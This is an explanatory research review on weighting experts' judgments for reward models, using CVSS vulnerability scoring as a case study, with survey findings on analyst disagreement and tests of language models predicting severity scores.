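The number of choices needed to estimate an expert's preferences may be manageable. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) started with 29 versions of a small model that summarised radiology reports, each trained on a different measure of quality. They used 100 pairwise choices from a simulated reader to estimate how much that reader cared about each measure, then merged the 29 versions using those weights. The simulated readers preferred their own merged model to an equal mixture in 91.7% of decided comparisons. Real radiologists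 may be less consistent than a language model following a description, and their differences may not fit the chosen measures. But if 100 choices were enough, a hospital could feasibly represent several outlooks.

The benefit depends on how varied the raters are. In simulated control tasks with ten annotators, *PrefMoE* (2026), which combines several reward components, performed about as well as a rival with one shared component. As the number of annotators rose to 100, *PrefMoE* performed steadily while the rival got worse.

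### The missing experiment

No study since 2025 appears to have trained a reward model on expert labels weighted by the experts' calibration. Huang and colleagues came closest, but they estimated reliability from agreement and didn't train a reward model. *TripScore* (2025) has "Expert-Calibrated Reward" in its title and used 203 travel experts, but it took the majority of three votes on each pair of travel plans and dropped pairs without a majority.

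In a useful experiment, doctors would answer seed cases with known outcomes and then judge a separate set of chatbot answers, giving probabilities for the facts and preferences for everything else. Researchers could train otherwise identical reward models with equal weights, performance weights and Dawid and Skene's weights. They could compare the reward models' accuracy on new cases with known outcomes, train a language model against each, and ask doctors outside the panel to judge the language models' answers. The most informative cases would be those where a minority of the panel was right, since equal weights and agreement-based weights would both tend to favour the wrong answer.

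## Security analysts who score the same flaw differently

Performance weights need cases with known outcomes. Computer security has them for the question of whether a program has a flaw, since anyone can test for one. But to decide which flaws to repair first, companies rely on analysts' opinions of how serious each one is. Most analysts express that opinion through the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains the system.

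### Eight answers and a formula

An analyst answers eight questions about a flaw. Four concern how easy it is to exploit: where the attacker must be (attack vector), whether the attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control (attack complexity), what access the attacker needs beforehand (privileges required), and whether another person must act (user interaction). Three concern the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The last concerns whether the harm spreads beyond the part of the system that the faulty component's security controls cover (scope). The eight answers form a vector.

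Each answer has a fixed numerical value, as Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *From Description to Score*, set out. If the scope is unchanged and there is some impact, the score is

```
exploitability = 8.22 · AV · AC · PR · UI
impact         = 6.42 · (1 - (1 - C) · (1 - I) · (1 - A))
score          = exploitability + impact, rounded up to one decimal, at most 10
```

where the letters are the initials of the questions. If the scope changes, the formula gives more weight to impact and multiplies the total by 1.08.

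Suppose a clinic's booking website lets a logged-in patient see everyone else's appointments. An analyst decides that an intruder could attack from anywhere on the internet (0.85), without special conditions (0.77) or another person's help (0.85), and could read all the confidential data (0.56) but change nothing. She adds that the intruder needs an ordinary account (0.62). The score is 6.5, which is Medium. A colleague objects that anyone can open an account in a minute, so the attack requires no privileges (0.85). That one change raises the score to 7.5, which is High.

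The CVSS base score formula resembles a reward model because it turns expert judgments into a number. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) describes how members of FIRST's working group labelled real flaws by severity and hired mathematicians to fit an equation to the labels. The CVSS specification doesn't explain some of the equation's features, such as a term raised to the 15th power.

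To test the formula, Mell and colleagues had 12 of the group's experts compare 66 common vectors in pairs, then combined their rankings by voting. The official scores were on average only 0.13 points from the nearest set of scores consistent with the combined ranking, so the formula represents its maintainers' collective view well. But these experts were given finished vectors, so the test didn't cover the step where the two analysts of the booking website disagreed. Analysts using CVSS still disagree about the answers even though a committee has settled the points, whereas the psychiatrists might have agreed on the answer to a yes-or-no criterion and still disputed its points.

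### What 196 users disagreed about

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who used CVSS at work. Each scored four of eight real security issues from short descriptions. The researchers focused on three questions that experienced analysts had called difficult, and took the correct answers from similar cases in FIRST's published examples.

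| Question | Flaw | Correct answer | Share who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Malformed PDF opened in Google Chrome | Network | About 70% |
| Attack vector | Malformed PDF opened in Adobe Acrobat | Local | About 60% |
| Attack vector | Interception of a banking app's connection | Network | About 60% |
| User interaction | Reflected cross-site scripting | Required | 76% |
| User interaction | Stored cross-site scripting | Required | 58% |
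| Scope | Both kinds of cross-site scripting | Changed | About 40% |
| Scope | Database flaw and both PDF flaws | Unchanged | About 60% |

Cross-site scripting is a website flaw that lets an attacker's code run in a visitor's browser. In the reflected kind, the victim has to follow a special link. In the stored kind, code saved on the site runs for anyone who opens the page. FIRST counts an ordinary visit to the page as user interaction, but many participants didn't.

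For each of the five flaws, about 60% of participants answered "unchanged" to the scope question, whether or not that was correct. The similar splits on such different flaws suggest that many people had trouble with the question itself. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." A majority vote would have recorded the wrong answer for both kinds of cross-site scripting, where the correct answer was "changed."

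The final score can hide these disagreements. The table shows the scores for the stored cross-site scripting flaw under each combination of answers on user interaction and scope, with the other six answers as in the official US database:

| | Scope changed | Scope unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| User interaction required | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| No user interaction | 6.4 | 5.4 |

FIRST's answers give a score of 5.4, and reversing its answers to both questions gives the same score. A developer who compared only the scores would count two analysts as agreeing even if they had answered a quarter of the questions differently.

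Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy. People who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read them. Some participants seem to have started from the score they wanted. One admitted arbitrarily choosing "physical" as the attack vector to force a low score. A model trained on that person's answers would learn the wrong attack vector for the flaw, even if the low score was sensible.

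The latest version of CVSS, released in 2023, drops the scope question. Analysts now rate harm to the vulnerable system separately from harm to other systems, as Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* shows. This should make their reasoning easier to see, but they still have to decide where one system ends and another begins.

### The same analyst nine months later

Nine months after the survey, 59 participants rescored two of the same issues, mixed with two that were new to them. Wunder and colleagues found that 68% changed at least one severity rating. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed, 27 upward and 24 downward, so the group hadn't become generally stricter or more lenient. If every rating had the same 43% chance of changing, about 68% of people would change at least one of their two, so the inconsistency doesn't seem to come from a few careless participants.

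Inconsistency within one person and disagreement between people can produce the same survey result. For example, 58% of analysts answered that stored cross-site scripting requires user interaction. If every analyst holds a firm view, nobody would change their answer in a second survey, and FIRST or an employer would have to settle the dispute with a rule. If instead every analyst is unsure and answers "required" 58% of the time, 49% would give a different answer the second time, and averaging several ratings from one analyst would work as well as asking several analysts.

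The truth is probably somewhere in between. One participant wrote of being in the camp that answers "required", but only "at the moment". The published comparison covers severity ratings, which depend on all eight answers, so it doesn't show how firmly people held their views on this question. Researchers could check this in the public survey data.

### Why scoring bodies differ

The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) has long been the reference source for CVSS scores. Software companies, researchers and other organisations can also register to publish and score flaws, and 458 had registered by mid-2025. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, compared the two sources on 44,180 flaws that both the NVD and another body had scored by January 2025. The scores differed in 61% of the 43,997 cases they analysed statistically.

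Some of the differences were systematic. VulDB, which publishes its own database of flaws, typically gave different answers from the NVD on three of the eight questions, while Oracle's answers almost always matched. When scores differed, software vendors scored flaws about 1.2 points higher, relative to the NVD, than other types of organisation did, and security researchers scored them about 1.1 points lower.

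Zhang and colleagues asked the NVD, six scoring bodies and seven other experts why scores differed, and sorted their explanations into eight causes. Missing detail was a common cause, because the NVD's analysts often have only a short public description, while a vendor knows its own code. Some records also cover several attack scenarios. One record included a difficult attack that depended on precise timing and an easier one that made the system unavailable. The scoring body chose the scenario with the greatest impact, but other bodies may combine the two. Scores also differed because the standard is ambiguous, especially about attack complexity.

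Sometimes both scores were right. A company that ships a program with extra protection switched on can reasonably score a flaw lower than the program's original developers do. Forcing the scores to match would make one less accurate.

Missing detail and unequal access to information each appeared in five of the paper's 12 example cases. The examples illustrate the causes and aren't a random sample, so they don't show how common each cause is.

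In one example, four organisations scored a flaw in software that isolates programs from the rest of a computer, and their published scores ranged from 7.5 to 8.6. Three answered that an attacker needs no privileges, and one answered "low". Two analysts who had tested the flaw answered "high". If the analysts were right, all four published answers were wrong, and more opinions based on the same description might not have helped. However, the analysts tested only one operating system, so their answers may not apply to others.

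Agreement between the NVD and other scoring bodies seems to have improved. Before 2025, 48% of these bodies differed from the NVD on at least one answer for the typical flaw they scored, and this later fell to 16%. The share of very short flaw descriptions also fell, from over 20% to 2.4%, which may have helped. But this comparison counts a flaw as agreed if only the other body scored it, so the drop to 16% could partly be due to the NVD scoring fewer flaws itself.

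### AI models judged by analysts' scores

Companies report flaws faster than analysts can score them, so researchers have tested whether AI models can do the scoring. They usually judge the models by how well their scores agree with analysts' scores.

Jafarikhah and colleagues had six models answer the CVSS questions for more than 31,000 flaws and compared their answers with the scores in the public CVE List, the main catalogue of known flaws. GPT-5 matched the published answer on user interaction 89% of the time, compared with 63% for always choosing the most common answer. On attack complexity, it matched 84.7% of the time, barely above the 83.9% for always choosing the most common answer. The models tended to make mistakes on the same flaws, and combining their answers helped only slightly.

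Some of these errors may be unavoidable when a model has only the description to work from. Zhang and colleagues found 159 groups of Microsoft flaws in which every flaw had the same description, type of weakness and affected product. In 75 of the groups, Microsoft had given the flaws different vectors. The flaws may really have differed, but a model could not work out how from the description.

Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, tested eight models on much longer texts, the reports that outside researchers submit to companies for payment. For each of 240 reports, the label was the vector that the company and the researcher had agreed on. With prompting alone, the best models chose the right severity level 49.6% of the time, while always answering "Medium" would have been right 39.2% of the time. Every combination of model and prompt scored at least 45% of the reports too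 high. These models are now well out of date, so current ones may be much more accurate.

Researchers usually earn more for more severe flaws, so a label based on an agreed vector may partly reflect a negotiation. Feng and colleagues count it as an error to assume the worst when information is missing, but NVD analysts told Zhang and colleagues that they sometimes have to do so. The same cautious answer could therefore count as wrong against one set of labels and right against another.

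Feng and colleagues also tried a stronger model on four reports. One report showed that a user could change an account's email address without entering a password. The model gave it a score of 6.1 on the assumption that an attacker could take over the account, although the report included no such claim. After Feng and colleagues rewrote the report to separate the researcher's claims from the observed effects, the model's score fell to 4.2, closer to the NVD's. Two published sets of human labels disagreed on three of the four reports, so most of the reports had no settled answer to compare with the model's.

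*A Test of Structured Threat Descriptions for Information Security* found that separating a description into parts didn't reduce differences between human raters overall, though it seemed to do so among the most expert.

Models can also give inconsistent answers. In *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026), an untuned model's score matched the score implied by its own vector only 3.4% of the time. Calculating the severity level from the vector raised accuracy from 20.8% to 43.5%, and fine-tuning raised it to 69.6%. But the scores the untuned model wrote directly had a smaller average error (1.58 points) than those calculated from its vectors (2.08 points). Like the participant who worked backwards from a low score, the model could give a reasonable overall score and still answer the individual questions incorrectly.

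Rodriguez-Cardenas, Lu and Gourley (2026), in *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning*, predicted CVSS scores from program code, using company data and a public dataset. *VLAI* (2025) predicted severity levels before any official score existed, and about 85% of the predictions matched the level that the vendor or the NVD later chose. The model could not have copied a published score, but it was still predicting an analyst's opinion.

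A model that accurately predicts one organisation's scores may not accurately predict another's. When Zhang and colleagues retrained an existing model and tested it separately on different organisations' scores, its accuracy on user interaction fell by about 40% for one organisation, Wordfence. If such a model were used as a reward, it would teach the scoring habits of the organisation that supplied its labels. None of these studies used its model as a reward, and the survey of model merging found no work in cybersecurity either.

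### Security judgments that can be checked later

Cooke's method checks experts' answers against known facts instead of other analysts' scores. Ryan, Mazzuchi and colleagues, including Cooke, applied it in *Quantifying information security risks using expert judgment elicitation* (2012) because there wasn't enough scientifically collected data on security risks. Two security specialists and two specialists in expert judgment developed the questions and tested them on a small group of experts. In structured interviews, experts then answered seed questions, which have known answers, and questions about the risks. The researchers used the results to build probability distributions for models of cyber attacks.

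The study shows that the method can work in security, but few others seem to have used it there since. Ten years later, Cooke's list of uses of structured expert judgment, *SEJ applications* (2022), had one entry for information security and 31 for natural hazards. A lack of seed questions may be one reason. In *Sources of security risk information*, de Wit, Pieters and van Gelder (2025) note that exact historical information about malicious acts is often missing.

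Some security judgments are easier to check than others:

| Judgment | What could settle it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Does an intruder need an account? | A controlled test | The answer may depend on the software's settings |
| Was this alert a real intrusion? | A full investigation | Nobody may investigate the alerts that analysts dismiss |
| Will attackers exploit this flaw within a year? | Records of attacks | Some attacks go unnoticed |
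| Does visiting a page count as user interaction? | FIRST's documents | The answer is a rule, not a fact about the flaw |
| Is a loss of privacy worse than an outage? | Nothing | The answer depends on what an organisation values |

Controlled tests are probably the best source of seed questions for CVSS because they check some of the same facts that analysts judge. An organisation could test a set of flaws, keep the results private, and ask analysts for the probability of each answer. Each flaw's description would have to specify the software's version and settings, so that an analyst's judgments didn't get less weight because the analyst had imagined a different system.

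Organisers could instead score analysts on how well they predict exploitation, which matters a great deal to security teams, but incomplete records could penalise a good forecaster. Suppose attackers exploit 20 of 100 flaws, and monitoring detects only ten of these cases. An analyst who gave each flaw a 20% chance was perfectly calibrated, but her forecast is twice the recorded rate. Applied to these yes-or-no outcomes, Cooke's accuracy formula would give her about 0.007, a clear fail, and would give a colleague who said 10% a perfect score. Asking whether a named public list will include the flaw by a certain date would produce a clear answer, but it would test how well analysts predict the list, including its gaps.

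Whether attackers exploit a flaw also depends on more than its severity. They might ignore a very damaging flaw because few organisations use the software, and repeatedly exploit a milder one in a popular program. FIRST, which maintains CVSS, warns that it measures severity, not risk. A good record of predicting attacks would therefore justify giving an analyst's judgment more weight on how likely an attack is, but not on how much harm it would do.

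Questions about FIRST's rules are the easiest to write. Wunder and colleagues asked seven, and people who answered more of them correctly also scored the flaws more accurately. But the official documents supplied the correct answers for both the questions and the scores, so this shows that some people knew the rules better, not that they judged danger better.

Seed questions can't settle how to weigh different kinds of harm. The CVSS formula gives a total loss of confidentiality and a total loss of availability the same value, 0.56. A hospital might reasonably care more about keeping its patient monitors running, while a law firm might put its clients' secrets first. CVSS has an optional environmental score that lets each organisation adjust the importance of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Analysts can therefore agree on the facts about a flaw without agreeing on priorities.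 But only 55% of the survey's participants used the optional scores at work, so many organisations may be relying on the formula's priorities without having chosen them.
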